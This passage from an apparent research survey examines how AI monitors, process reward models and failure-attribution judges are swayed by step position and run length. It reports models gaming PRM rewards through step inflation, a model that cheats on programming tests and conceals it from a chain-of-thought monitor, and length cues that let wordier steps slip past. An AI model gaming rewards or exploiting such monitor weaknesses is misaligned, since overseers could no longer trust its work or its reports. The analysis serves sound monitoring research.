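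A judge can still score poorly when position doesn't predict the labels. In TRAIL, people marked the errors in 143 long agent traces of about 32 recorded operations each. The best position rules are right on only 10% of its information-retrieval traces and 3% of its coding traces. The GPT-4o judge never named the labeled step, although it came within two steps of it in 18% of the traces. People had marked more than one error in 81% of the traces, so the judge may sometimes have found a real error other than the labeled one.

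### The choice of rule decides the comparison

A paper can overstate its method's lead by comparing the method with an unsuitable position rule. This happens with Who&When Pro, a larger successor to Who&When. Who&When Pro created its failures by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step, which caused an error there, and then letting the run continue.

*ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to find the decisive step from another language model's activations. The trained model was right on 91.4% of its 1,251 Who&When Pro test runs. In the same paper, always choosing the first step scored 7.4% and random guessing scored 25.7%.

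But the errors in Who&When Pro mostly come late. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) tested a rule that names either the final step or the one before it, depending on which does better for that agent system on other tasks. It was right on 51.4% of 6,257 runs. ReCast still scores about 40 points higher, although the two papers used different sets of runs. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 63.6% when Jin and colleagues had it check the steps one at a time, which is 56 points above always-first but only about 12 points above the late-step rule.

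Even one benchmark may need several rules. In Who&When Pro, which includes eight agent systems, the late-step rule is right on 78.8% of one system's runs and none of another's. On AFTraj, a benchmark of 163 test failures, Xu and Gao found that always naming the first turn is never right, always naming the last is right 9.8% of the time, and always naming the fourth is right 25.8% of the time.

### Can we tell how a given judge got its score?

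A high score for always-last shows that a monitor can score well on the benchmark without reading the trajectory, but it doesn't show that any given monitor did so. On the tau-bench runs, the judges erred in the opposite direction. They scored below always-last because they looked for early causes.

A negative lift doesn't show that a monitor ignores the content either. Who&When Pro also includes runs by agents that answer questions about videos. On 168 of these, from a system called DeepVideoDiscovery, always-last is right 73.2% of the time and GPT-4.1 66.1%. But Xu and Gao found that GPT-4.1 located 27 of the 45 errors that came before the final step, all of which always-last misses. GPT-4.1 scored lower overall because it missed 39 errors that were at the final step.

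On 748 runs from a second video system, EVA, GPT-4.1 behaved almost exactly like the rule. It named the final step 744 times and found 2 of the 348 errors that were one step earlier. Even this doesn't settle whether it was following the step number. A monitor that reads every step could also end up blaming the last one, because later steps inherit an earlier mistake and can show stronger signs of failure than the mistake itself, as Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*

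To test whether judges use a cue, Xu and Gao moved the cue and left the error in place in 311 runs of ALFAgent, an agent that plays text games. In these runs, the agent's written reasoning stops at the faulty step, a side effect of how the benchmark's creators inserted the errors. A rule that names the last step with any reasoning identifies the faulty step in 310 of the 311 runs, without using the content of the text.

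The experimenters filled the empty reasoning fields after the error with plausible text about the task, so the reasoning now continued to the end of the run at step 30. If GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 had been relying on the point where the reasoning stopped, their answers should have moved to step 30. None of their 361 correct answers at the old stopping point did. Accuracy fell by 4 points for GPT-4.1 and 9 for Claude Sonnet 5. A simple word classifier, which scores each step separately and so can't detect where the reasoning stops, also lost 9 points.

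Xu and Gao fine-tuned two Qwen models, with 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, on the benchmark's labels for other ALFAgent runs. Both found the error in at least 99.7% of the unaltered test runs, about 41 points more than GPT-4.1. With the added text, the smaller model fell to about 1% and the larger one to about 66%, averaged over two training runs each. Before fine-tuning, the same text had lowered the larger model's accuracy by only 4.5 points.

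At most 8.4% of the fine-tuned models' answers moved to step 30, the last step with reasoning, so the models had not simply learned to name that step. Most of the correct answers they lost moved to other steps in the later part of the run. Counting only answers at step 30 would therefore have missed most of the models' dependence on the cue, which the fall in accuracy revealed.

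## Judging whole runs and chains of thought by their length

A monitor that judges whole runs often judges each step first and then combines the results. How it combines them can make the verdict depend on the run's length, even if length doesn't affect how it judges each step.

### Flagging a run when any step looks bad

Suppose a monitor flags a run if it flags any step, and it wrongly flags 1% of good steps. If these false alarms are independent, the monitor passes a clean run of n steps with probability 0.99^n. Suppose also that each faulty run contains one bad step, which the monitor flags 70% of the time.

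| Steps in the run | Clean runs flagged | Faulty runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 73% |
| 100 | 63% | 89% |
| 500 | 99% | 99.8% |

The hit rate for whole runs rises with length, even though the monitor is no better at spotting the bad step. At 500 steps it flags almost every faulty run, but in about 30% of them it misses the bad step and flags only good ones.

To flag no more than 1% of clean 100-step runs, the monitor could flag only one good step in 10,000. That takes a stricter cut-off, which also lets more bad steps through. An operator could set a separate cut-off for each run length, but that would create a length shortcut: the monitor might flag the $40 refund in a 5-step run and pass the same refund in a 100-step run.

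In practice, false alarms are unlikely to be independent. If a monitor tends to flag a harmless tool that a few runs use constantly, its false alarms are concentrated in those runs, and the share of clean runs it flags grows more slowly with run length than in the table. An operator has to measure that growth on clean runs of different lengths.

### Products, minima and averages

*VersaPRM* (2025) uses three rules to turn a PRM's step scores into one score for the run: the minimum, the average and the score of the last step. Other papers use the product or the geometric mean. The table shows what each rule returns if every good step scores 0.98 and a bad step, somewhere before the end, scores 0.10.

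| Rule | Clean, 5 steps | Clean, 50 steps | One bad step in 5 | One bad step in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Geometric mean | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| Average | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Minimum | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Last step | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Unlike the product, the two means don't penalize long clean runs. But the bad step lowers them less when the run is longer, so a cut-off of 0.9 catches it in the short run and misses it in the long one.

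The minimum doesn't change with length in this example only because the good steps all score the same. A run's lowest score is below the cut-off exactly when at least one step's score is, so using the minimum is equivalent to the any-step rule. Suppose the scores of good steps follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.03. The lowest score in a clean run then averages 0.85 over 10 steps, 0.82 over 100 and 0.81 over 500. The minimum falls much more slowly than the product, but a cut-off chosen on short runs will still flag too many long ones.

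The right rule depends on what the scores mean. Zhang and colleagues consider a product or minimum generally acceptable when each score is the probability that the step is correct. PRMs trained on sampled completions instead estimate the chance of eventual success. Multiplying these estimates is wrong because they depend on one another, and the last one already takes the whole solution into account. In their tests, the last score worked best for these PRMs, but it worked worse than the product or minimum for PRMs trained on human labels or an LLM judge's verdicts.

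In *StrictPRMBench*, Zheng (2026) measured the product's length effect in best-of-N selection, where a model writes many solutions to a problem and a PRM picks one. Zheng took pools of 32 solutions, deleted one step from a solution, had the PRM score the shortened copy, and put it into the pool in place of another candidate. Deleting a step removes a factor below 1, so the product rises unless the remaining steps score lower than before.

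In all 14 comparisons, covering seven PRMs on two mathematics benchmarks, the deletion changed the selected solution more often under the product than under the geometric mean. The difference averaged 9.6 percentage points and was statistically significant in 11 comparisons. The swap sometimes removed the solution that a rule had originally picked, which would force a change. When Zheng excluded those cases, the gap remained, and every remaining change was a switch to the shortened solution.

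After that exclusion, the effect for the Qwen PRM was small and not significant on either benchmark, at 1.3 and 2.0 points. On the unedited pools for MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the product and the geometric mean picked different solutions for 216 problems with this PRM. They still reached the right answer almost equally often, 372 and 369 times, so final-answer accuracy can hide how much the choice of rule matters.

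### Models that learn to change the number of steps

The runs discussed so far were fixed, but when developers train a model to raise its PRM score, the model can change the number of steps in its runs instead of improving its work.

*ScalePRM* describes this in a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model trained by reinforcement learning. In one version, a solution with n steps, of which the PRM marked k correct, earned the reward

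0.4 × k/n + 0.6 × y

where y is 1 if the PRM accepted the whole solution and 0 if it did not. The model learned to split simple operations into many small steps, which the paper calls step inflation. It solved one problem in 19 steps early in training and took 39 steps for the same problem later, spreading a simple addition over several intermediate calculations.

The gain per solution is tiny. If the PRM marks one step wrong in both versions, k/n rises from 18/19 to 38/39, which adds about 0.01 to the reward. But the training method rescales rewards within each group of 16 solutions to the same problem. When all 16 get the same verdict y, their rewards differ only in the step average, so even a small advantage can influence training. Of the four reward designs tested in the paper, this one gave the lowest test accuracy.

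Step counts also grew under a second design, which used the PRM's verdict on each step to decide which parts of a solution to reinforce. As the solutions lengthened, the PRM marked few of their steps wrong, and the paper concludes that the PRM had trouble evaluating long solutions. If so, training had led the model to write solutions in which the PRM was less likely to catch errors.

A third design divided each step's reward by the number of steps, and the model responded by putting its whole solution into a single step. *Stop Summation* (2025) reports that a model whose training penalized responses with more steps similarly ended up writing one step with an enormous number of tokens. How a model divides its work partly affects the number of steps in a run, so training it against a monitor whose score depends on that number can teach it to change the number.

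### Counting steps as a failure detector

Length can also predict failure because failed runs really are longer. Besides testing position rules, Naagarajan and Streif measured how well length alone detects failed runs. They used 660 airline and retail runs by an agent based on Llama 3.1 8B, and only 64 of those runs succeeded.

Their detector scores a run by its largest activation distance, which their internal localizer also uses to pick a step. They compared the detector with length, step count, an LLM judge that read the full transcript, and a text embedding, which is a numerical summary of the agent's messages, scored by its distance from successful runs.

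| Detector | AUROC, all runs | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript length | 0.640 | 0.740 | 0.456 |
| Step count | 0.716 | 0.769 | 0.585 |
| Text embedding | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.612 |
| LLM judge (Mistral-Small-24B) | 0.433 | 0.417 | 0.521 |
| Internal activations | 0.787 | 0.783 | 0.794 |

Counting steps worked better than having this judge read the transcript. The judge called 99% of the runs failures, and the probabilities behind its verdicts ranked the runs no better than chance. Naagarajan and Streif attribute this to the task, in which a successful run can end in the same polite hand-off as a failed one. Step count also beat two kinds of detector, which look for repeated or unusual sequences of tool calls and scored at most 0.670.

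The apparent reversal of the length cue on retail tasks could easily be chance. The published counts imply that only 18 retail runs succeeded, which gives the retail figure of 0.456 a standard error of about 0.07. It is safer to conclude that length is a useful cue on airline tasks and shows no sign of being useful on retail tasks. A monitor that learned from the airline runs to treat long transcripts as suspicious would gain nothing from doing so on the retail runs.

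The combined figures are hard to interpret because runs fail at different rates in the two domains, 77% in airline and 96% in retail. A detector can look better or worse on the combined runs merely because its scores tend to be higher in one domain. The text embedding, for example, does worse on the combined runs than in either domain alone.

The activation detector outperforms transcript length by 0.147, a statistically significant difference. But step count is the stronger baseline, and the paper's planned tests don't include it. On airline tasks, the detector outperforms step count by only 0.014. Most of its advantage comes from the retail tasks, which have 18 successes.

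### Regressing out length

To check whether the activation detector was just measuring length, Naagarajan and Streif fitted a line that predicts each run's score from the logarithm of its transcript length. They subtracted the prediction from the score and computed the AUROC of the residual, so that a long run counts as suspicious only if its score is high for its length. The detector's AUROC fell from 0.787 to 0.679, which is still above the 0.5 expected by chance, so it was picking up something besides length.

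The size of the drop does not show how much the detector relied on length, because the regression can also remove real evidence of failure. Naagarajan and Streif observe that failing airline agents work longer before giving up. Getting stuck can both lengthen a run and change the agent's activations. The regression attributes all the variation that the score shares with length to length, including variation caused by the failure.

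Subtracting the fitted line can penalize a detector that doesn't use length. Suppose half of all runs fail, the detector has an AUROC of 0.79, and length alone has an AUROC of 0.74. Suppose also that the detector's scores and length are normally distributed, and that they are unrelated among runs with the same outcome. The fitted line still slopes upward, because failed runs have higher scores and are longer on average. Subtracting it lowers the detector's AUROC to 0.74.

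In Naagarajan and Streif's data this error is probably small. With 90% of runs failing and an AUROC of 0.640 for length, the same calculation lowers 0.787 only to about 0.78. Most of the drop to 0.679 must have another cause. One candidate is that the detector scores a run by the largest distance among its steps. A longer run has more chances to contain one unusual step, which tends to raise its score, and it is legitimate to remove that effect.

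Naagarajan and Streif's comparison of combining rules on other sets of runs fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Averaging the distances over all steps gives long runs no such advantage. Switching from the largest distance to the average lowered the AUROC only from 0.781 to 0.762 on 165 runs, but from 0.810 to 0.651 on another 150. They argue instead that the largest distance works well because a single step where the agent gives up stands out in agent runs and an average would dilute it, which would also explain the fall.

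The regression can also leave some of the length effect in place. It removes only a straight-line relationship with log length, and fits one line to both domains although length behaves differently in each. It also doesn't adjust for step count, which was the better predictor of failure. The residual AUROC of 0.679 is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on what the detector learned from content. Comparing failed and successful runs with similar numbers of steps would avoid the straight-line assumption, but would still discard any evidence in the length itself. Padding experiments avoid both problems because the experimenter sets the length.

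### Length and wrong answers

Length also predicts failure on arithmetic tasks, where failing means finishing the work with a wrong answer. Naagarajan and Streif gave agents a calculator and tested them on GSM8K and on FinQA, a set of questions about financial tables and text.

| Task and agent | Runs | AUROC, length alone | AUROC, internal activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama 8B | 100 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
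| GSM8K, Qwen 7B | 1,319 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| GSM8K, Mistral 24B | 300 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| GSM8K, Qwen 32B | 300 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| FinQA, Llama 8B | 191 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| FinQA, Qwen 7B | 191 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| FinQA, Mistral 24B | 191 | 0.56 | 0.76 |

Longer runs were more often wrong in all seven sets, but the strength of this link varied widely. The paper reports that the activations beat the text embedding in six of the seven sets. They beat length in only four, tied with it in one and did worse in two.

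Studies of uncertainty, which try to predict from a model's output whether its answer is right, also find that length is a strong but unreliable cue. According to *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), length alone separates right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended mathematics, but 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions. The AUROC fell for all eight models, by 0.079 to 0.220, when they moved to a different kind of task. Length was about as predictive in models without reasoning training as in models with it, which suggests that the cue comes more from the tasks than from reasoning training.

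In *U-Space* (2026), length alone scored 0.686, only 0.010 below the best conventional uncertainty method. In an evaluation that controlled for length, the score for length alone fell to 0.524, close to guessing, while the paper's own method lost 0.018. An uncertainty score or a monitor's score can therefore seem to work well while adding little to a token count. Detecting this requires comparing the score with length on the same runs.

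### Does longer reasoning give a monitor more evidence?

A chain-of-thought monitor might do better on long reasoning because the model has written down more of what it is doing. But longer reasoning also contains more passages that could look suspicious, which could lead the monitor to flag more good runs as well as more bad ones, as the any-step rule does.

OpenAI found in its December 2025 monitorability evaluations that longer chains of thought are generally easier to monitor. But it compared models at different levels of reasoning effort, so the content of the reasoning changed along with its length.

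Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, come closer to separating the two. They first trained the open model GPT-OSS-120B to reason more briefly. An LLM judge then rated its reasoning from 0 to 4 for completeness and legibility. On GPQA-Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science questions, the combined rating fell from 3.79 to 3.48. They then trained the shortened model to make its reasoning more informative about its output. This recovered 56% of the lost rating while keeping 80% of the reduction in tokens. Much of the loss therefore came from what the model left out, not from brevity itself.

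Their second experiment measured detection in a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to cheat on programming tests and to hide this from a monitor that read only its reasoning. The monitor initially caught 1.4% of the cheating. After the model received the same kind of training for informative reasoning, the monitor caught 37.4%, and its false-alarm rate rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. When the researchers instead rewarded the model just for writing more, its reasoning became about as long (the averages were 233 and 237 tokens), but the monitor caught only 3.9% of the cheating.

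This is good evidence that extra words alone do little to help a monitor, at least when the model has learned to conceal what it is doing. The informative reasoning helped because it revealed more about the model's output. But the experiment compared reasoning from differently trained models, so it doesn't show how lengthening a given piece of reasoning would change the monitor's verdict.

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 language models as monitors on 1,505 pairs of responses. Each pair contains a harmful or dishonest response and a benign one to the same request. Responses range from tens of tokens to several thousand, but the paper doesn't break down misses or false alarms by length, or report how well length alone would tell the two responses apart. This matters because the benchmark doesn't match the responses in a pair for length. A refusal, for instance,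 may well be shorter than the harmful answer.

The benchmark shows why a higher hit rate doesn't prove that a monitor has found more evidence. When Yang and colleagues told monitors to quote the evidence for any misbehavior they reported, Gemini 2.5 Flash's miss rate on bad responses fell from 15% to 7%, but its false-alarm rate rose from 36% to 58%. The responses were the same, so the monitor had become more likely to flag responses in general. Longer reasoning could have the same effect, which would show up only in the false-alarm rate on benign reasoning of the same length.

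No known study varies the length of a chain of thought while keeping its content fixed and measures how a monitor's verdict changes. *U-Space* includes a similar experiment for uncertainty methods. It keeps the question and answer fixed and adds irrelevant filler to the reasoning. To test a chain-of-thought monitor, an experimenter would add the same filler to reasoning that reveals misbehavior and to matching benign reasoning, then compare the changes in the hit rate and the false-alarm rate.

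## How monitors' verdicts vary with step position

Several groups have sorted their test results by step number or run length without altering any transcript. Most find a trend, but in these runs the content of the steps also changes with position.

### Wrong steps early and late in a solution

For *PRMBENCH*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) assembled 6,216 test solutions, mostly by having GPT-4o rewrite correct PRM800K solutions to contain errors of a chosen kind. They grouped the wrong steps by position, from step 2 to about step 11. Two PRMs, Math-Shepherd-7B and ReasonEval-7B, caught a gradually larger share of the wrong steps at later positions, while proprietary language models prompted as judges caught about the same share throughout.

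The comparison covers only wrong steps, so it gives the hit rate at each position but not the false-alarm rate. Over the whole benchmark, ReasonEval-7B catches 21% of wrong steps and wrongly flags 4.5% of correct ones. If its scores drift downward through a solution, more of the late steps will fall below the cut-off, whether they are wrong or correct. Math-Shepherd's training could produce such a drift, because the completion labels it learned from tend to mark late steps as wrong more often than early ones.

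The rewritten solutions also contain about two wrong steps each on average, so a wrong step late in a solution is more likely than an early one to follow another mistake. A PRM may give the late step a lower score partly because of that earlier mistake.

### The lowest score on the last step

Zhang and colleagues measured how often each PRM gave its lowest score to the last step of a solution, which usually states the answer. They used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write eight solutions to each problem in several mathematics test sets. If every step of an eight-step solution were equally likely to score lowest, the last one would do so 12.5% of the time. For four PRMs, the share was above 40%.

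| PRM | Lowest score is on the last step | Errors located when the final answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | Over 40% | 13.9% |
| EurusPRM-Stage1 | Over 40% | 23.5% |
| EurusPRM-Stage2 | Over 40% | 27.4% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | Over 40% | 27.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Much lower | 53.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Much lower | 58.1% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that some PRMs have shifted from judging the process to judging the answer. They attribute this shift to tuning PRMs for best-of-N selection, which rewards only correct answers. Whether a solution's score is the minimum or the product of its step scores, the lowest-scoring step affects it most. These PRMs often score the last step lowest, so that step often determines which solution is selected.

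A low score on the last step can still be correct. When the answer is wrong, a PRM that has learned to predict eventual success should score the last step lowest, because the solution could still have recovered at any earlier step. A majority vote among the eight solutions gets 66% of the problems right on average, so perhaps a third of the solutions or somewhat more end in a wrong answer. A good value model could score the last step lowest in most of those, which would be close to 40% of all solutions.

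The right-hand column of the table mostly measures how good each PRM is at finding errors, so it gives little support to the charge of answer-judging. The four PRMs locate few errors in solutions whose final answer is right, but they do about as badly on other faulty solutions. On Omni-MATH, which supplies half of these cases, Math-Shepherd locates 14.7% of the errors when the answer is right and 14.2% of the errors in all faulty solutions. For Qwen's 7-billion-parameter PRM, the figures are 56.0% and 55.2%.

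Both papers date from 2025, and the PRMs with the strongest trends were among the older ones tested or were trained on final outcomes. Qwen's then-new PRMs, trained on completion labels that an LLM judge had confirmed, gave their lowest score to the last step far less often. PRMs therefore do not necessarily show this drift toward the last step, and newer models need to be tested separately.

### Accuracy on longer runs

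For agent runs, the clearest breakdown of results is by run length. In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested seven prompted language models and three multi-agent systems on finding the decisive step in 869 failed runs. These baselines were right on 35% to 50% of the short runs but on fewer than 15% of the longest. The paper's own system, also called TRAJDEBUG, stayed above 20% on the longest runs. It looks for errors one step at a time, requires a quotation as evidence for each error, and tracks whether the agent later repaired it. It then chooses the decisive step from the errors that still seem to matter.

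The task sets differ in more than length. The table averages the published accuracies of the seven prompted models on each set.

| Task set | Average steps | Seven prompted models | TRAJDEBUG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, algorithm-generated | 9 | 40% | 48% |
| GAIA (research questions) | 29 | 30% | 39% |
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 29 | 46% | 53% |
| Who&When, hand-crafted | 52 | 18% | 22% |
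| WebShop (online shopping) | 52 | 22% | 26% |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 60 | 13% | 26% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 120 | 14% | 24% |

The two sets with 29 steps differ by 16 points, while ALFWorld and SWE-Bench Pro show no difference even though SWE-Bench Pro is twice as long. The kind of task evidently matters a lot, so a chart that pools the sets by length mixes the effect of task with the effect of length.

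Longer runs also have more steps to choose from, so a random guess is right roughly 11% of the time on a 9-step run but 1% of the time on a 120-step run. The prompted models are less accurate on the longest set than on the shortest, but their accuracy relative to guessing rises from about 3.5 times to about 17 times.

Many of the additional steps in a longer run are also plausible wrong answers. Annotators found 381 errors in 50 of the failed runs, or 7.6 per run, and longer runs had more. Only one error in each run was decisive, so a monitor could recognize every error and still choose the wrong one. Of the other 331 errors, the agent later repaired 62%, and 7% were harmless because nothing later depended on them.

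The prompted models did not read the long runs in full, either. Qi and colleagues cut each step to 2,048 characters and the whole transcript to 16,384 tokens, which leaves about 137 tokens per step in a 120-step run. Raising the per-step limit did not improve average accuracy. But when they gave TRAJDEBUG similarly truncated input instead of its usual summaries of earlier steps, its accuracy on SWE-Bench Pro fell from 24% to 15%. The same language model scored 17% there when prompted directly. Missing text may therefore explain some of the baselines' drop in accuracy on long runs.

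### Late steps that inherit an early error

Late steps can look worse than the early mistake they build on, an effect Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues call downstream contamination. By then the agent is working from a corrupted record, and its failed tool calls and repeated retries stand out.

In one example, an agent must find a command shown in a video. It writes code that loops over the results of a web search, but the search returns nothing and the program crashes. The decisive step is the faulty code, yet the initial scoring method gives its highest score to the next step, which contains the error message. This shifts blame toward later steps, as a position shortcut would, but the method is responding to the step's content.

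Their system, SOAP, tries to pass the blame back. It first gives each step a base score, S, using the activations of a language model. The score is high when the step has little of the pattern that is common across a collection of failed runs. SOAP then estimates how much each later step depends on each earlier one from the model's attention, which measures how strongly the model draws on one part of a text when it processes another. If w_it is the share of step t's attention that goes to the earlier step i, the evidence passed back to step i is

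B_i = Σ (w_it × S_t) / Σ w_it, summing over all later steps t

and the final score is

S_i + γB_i

where γ, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the correction. Dividing by the sum of the weights stops early steps from gaining merely because more steps follow them.

Suppose the base scores in the kettle run are 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, so the closing message looks worse than the refund. Only the closing message follows the refund, so B_4 is 0.6. With γ at 0.6, the refund's score becomes 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.86. The closing message has nothing after it and stays at 0.6. The first three steps can reach at most 0.66, whatever the attention weights, so SOAP now selects the refund.

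If monitors simply flag steps that come too late, a rule that favors early steps might work just as well. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues tested three such position heuristics on the same base scores. Two subtract a penalty that grows with the step number, one from the raw scores and the other after putting each run's scores on a common scale. The third selects the earliest of the five highest-scoring steps. A fourth alternative keeps SOAP's formula but weights all later steps equally.

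| Correction | Who&When, algorithm-generated | CORRECT-Error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.2% | 61.4% |
| Position penalty, rescaled scores | 40.7% | 61.6% |
| Position penalty, raw scores | 22.2% | 41.7% |
| Earliest of the top five | 21.2% | 4.5% |
| Equal weights for all later steps | 40.2% | 60.8% |
| Attention weights (SOAP) | 47.6% | 61.8% |

CORRECT-Error is a larger collection of 2,226 failed runs. The two crude heuristics fail badly on both datasets. Taking the earliest of five candidates always selects step 1 in a run of five steps or fewer, and the raw penalty probably outweighs the small base scores. The rescaled penalty is the fair comparison, and SOAP beats it by 7 points on Who&When but by only 0.2 points on CORRECT-Error.

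The 7-point lead also depends on how many of a step's links to earlier steps SOAP keeps. It can keep all of them or only the strongest few, and for these runs, keeping just one worked best on the researchers' validation data. Accuracy falls to 41.8% with two links and to 40.2% with all of them, the same as with equal weights. Each test set here has only 63 runs.

The correction adds a similar 6.9 points on the algorithm-generated runs with a second language model. With either model, it adds between 0 and 2.3 points on the hand-crafted part of Who&When and the two parts of TraceElephant, another benchmark, which is no more than about one run per test set. Downstream contamination clearly affects some runs, but the gains from correcting it are too uneven to show that it is the main reason monitors choose the wrong step.

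### Position written into the monitor

Some systems favor certain positions by design. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *StepFinder*, argue that agent failures often begin with early decisions, while models that score each step's content tend to blame later anomalies. Their small neural network therefore scores step t of a T-step run as

ℓ_t + βΔ_t + γb_t, with b_t = −(t − 1)/(T − 1)

Here ℓ_t is a learned score, and Δ_t measures how abruptly the network's representation of the run changes at that step. The last term is a position prior that subtracts nothing from the first step and γ from the last.

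Zhu and colleagues set γ to 0.4 for the algorithm-generated part of Who&When and to 0.75 for the hand-crafted part. During training, the network converts each step's score to a probability with a softmax. If the other terms are equal, the first step is therefore 1.5 times (e^0.4) as probable as the last on the algorithm-generated part and 2.1 times (e^0.75) as probable on the hand-crafted part.

Removing the prior lowered StepFinder's accuracy from 29.6% to 27.0% on the algorithm-generated runs and from 23.0% to 20.1% on the hand-crafted ones. These drops amount to about three of 126 runs and two of 58. The test doesn't measure all of StepFinder's reliance on position, because the rest of the network processes the steps in order and could learn where the labels tend to occur.

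When Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues retrained StepFinder with a different language model supplying its input, it scored only 15.87% on the algorithm-generated runs, almost the same as the always-first rule (15.9%). The match suggests that this version may do little more than favor the start of the run, but it is weak evidence. The StepFinder figure averages results from test sets of 63 runs, while the always-first figure covers all 126. With another language model, StepFinder scored 18.9%. Two methods can also reach the same accuracy by being right on different runs, so counting how often StepFinder picks step 1 would be a better check.

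The SOAP paper also tests a rule that always picks the longest step. The rule is right on 19% of the algorithm-generated runs and 20% of the hand-crafted ones, compared with 12% and 5% for random guessing. It beats the retrained StepFinder on both sets of runs without using the content of any step.

TRAJDEBUG's final prompt instructs the language model to select the step where a mistake originated and to prefer the earliest when candidates are otherwise similar. But the prompt also describes steps 1 to 3 as often normal exploration, to be blamed only if they clearly introduce the root cause. This discourages the model from choosing the second step, which is the correct answer in about a quarter of the algorithm-generated Who&When runs. The paper's ablations don't test the system without this instruction about early steps.

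Another of TRAJDEBUG's rules depends on run length. The system normally drops an error that the agent later repaired, but keeps it as a candidate if the repair took more than half the run. Suppose an agent books the wrong flight and corrects the booking 20 steps later. This rule would keep the mistake as a candidate in a 30-step run but not in a 120-step run. The reasoning is that a late repair leaves too little time to finish the task, which is sensible if the agent has a fixed number of steps. But if a run is short only because its task was simple, the rule can keep an error that did no lasting harm.

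SOAP also has a position bias, though a smaller one. Its correction uses evidence from later steps, so it can raise the score of any step except the last. This helps when the final step only repeats an earlier error, but it could hurt on a benchmark like tau-bench, where Naagarajan and Streif found that the label was often on the last step.

A position prior can be statistically sound when it matches how often decisive steps occur at each position. In the benchmarks used to test SOAP, the decisive steps fall, on average, in the first half of the run, whereas in Qi and colleagues' customer-service and software runs they often fall in the middle or later. A prior tuned on one group would therefore make a monitor less accurate on the other.

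### What else changes along a run

Even when a monitor has no position prior, its accuracy can change with position because the mix of error types changes. Suppose a monitor catches 60% of overconfident claims and 20% of circular arguments at every step position. If overconfident claims make up 30% of early errors and 80% of late ones, and circular arguments make up the rest, the monitor will catch 32% of early errors and 52% of late ones.

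The kinds of error in PRMBench do vary with step position. The first wrong step comes at step 4.9 on average in solutions with circular reasoning and at step 11.4 in those with overconfident claims. ReasonEval-7B scores 50.1 on circular reasoning and 66.0 on overconfident claims, so the mix of errors could explain at least part of its rise in accuracy at later steps. The mix explains Math-Shepherd's results poorly, because that model scores slightly lower on overconfident claims (47.7 against 50.3). The proprietary models average 62.0 on circular reasoning and 70.7 on overconfident claims, so their accuracy should have risen too, but it stayed level. These scores also count correct steps, so they are only a rough guide to hit rates. Song and colleagues don't break down the position results by kind of error.

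Problem difficulty also changes with step position, because only long solutions have late steps and harder problems tend to need longer solutions. In ProcessBench, faulty solutions are longer on OlympiadBench than on the easier MATH. A PRM that Zhang and colleagues trained on PRM800K located 48% of the errors on MATH and 36% on OlympiadBench. If a chart pooled the two sets, harder problems would make up more of the late positions, which could make the PRM seem to get worse with position or hide a real improvement.

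The third difference is how much earlier history a monitor can compare a step with. In the τ²-bench runs that Qi and colleagues labeled, 46% of the decisive errors contradict something earlier in the run, such as a tool's output. The first step can't contain such an error. Later steps have more history to contradict, but a monitor may no longer have all of it. SOAP drops the oldest steps once its input exceeds 8,192 tokens. When TRAJDEBUG checks a step for errors, it allows up to 3,000 characters for each of the previous two steps and at most 600 for steps more than five back. In the kettle run, TRAJDEBUG would have the returns policy in detail if the refund came right after the policy, but only a short summary if ten lookups came between them.

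Researchers could compare early and late steps that match in error type, problem and available history, and report false alarms as well as hits. But they can match only on what the dataset records, and in a benchmark with 58 runs, the groups quickly become tiny as they match on more criteria. Placing the same action at several points in a transcript removes the need to find matching steps, though researchers still have to make sure the action is equally wrong at each point.

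## Lengthening a step without changing what it says

A step's length is easier to change than its position, because the step can stay where it is in the argument. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *CoLD*, lengthened the steps of mathematical solutions while keeping their meaning, then gave both versions to the same PRM. The longer steps tended to score higher. (This is a different team from the one behind ProcessBench.)

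The researchers lengthened steps either by repeating their text or by having the language model DeepSeek rewrite each one at slightly greater length. They instructed DeepSeek to keep the number of steps the same and leave any mistakes in place. For example, one step calculates that r = √(0² + 3²) = 3. The repeated version includes this calculation twice, while DeepSeek's version adds an opening statement about simplifying the equation. A manual check of 300 rewritten sentences found that 95.3% had kept their meaning.

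This bias makes a monitor more lenient. With a cut-off of 0.5, a monitor flags a wrong step that scores 0.45 but passes a wordier version that scores 0.55. The any-step rule has the opposite effect, since it flags longer runs more often.

### Two routes from a step to its score

Zheng, Zhu and colleagues describe the bias with a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show what affects what. Two routes lead from a step to its score:

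- step → correctness → score
- step → length → score

A PRM should use only the first. Let P(c, ℓ) be the score of a step with correctness c and length ℓ, and let c* and ℓ* be neutral reference values. (The paper's equations also include a noise variable, omitted here.) The length bias is the change in score when only the length changes:

P(c*, ℓ) − P(c*, ℓ*)

The total effect of correctness and length is P(c, ℓ) − P(c*, ℓ*). Subtracting the length bias from it leaves

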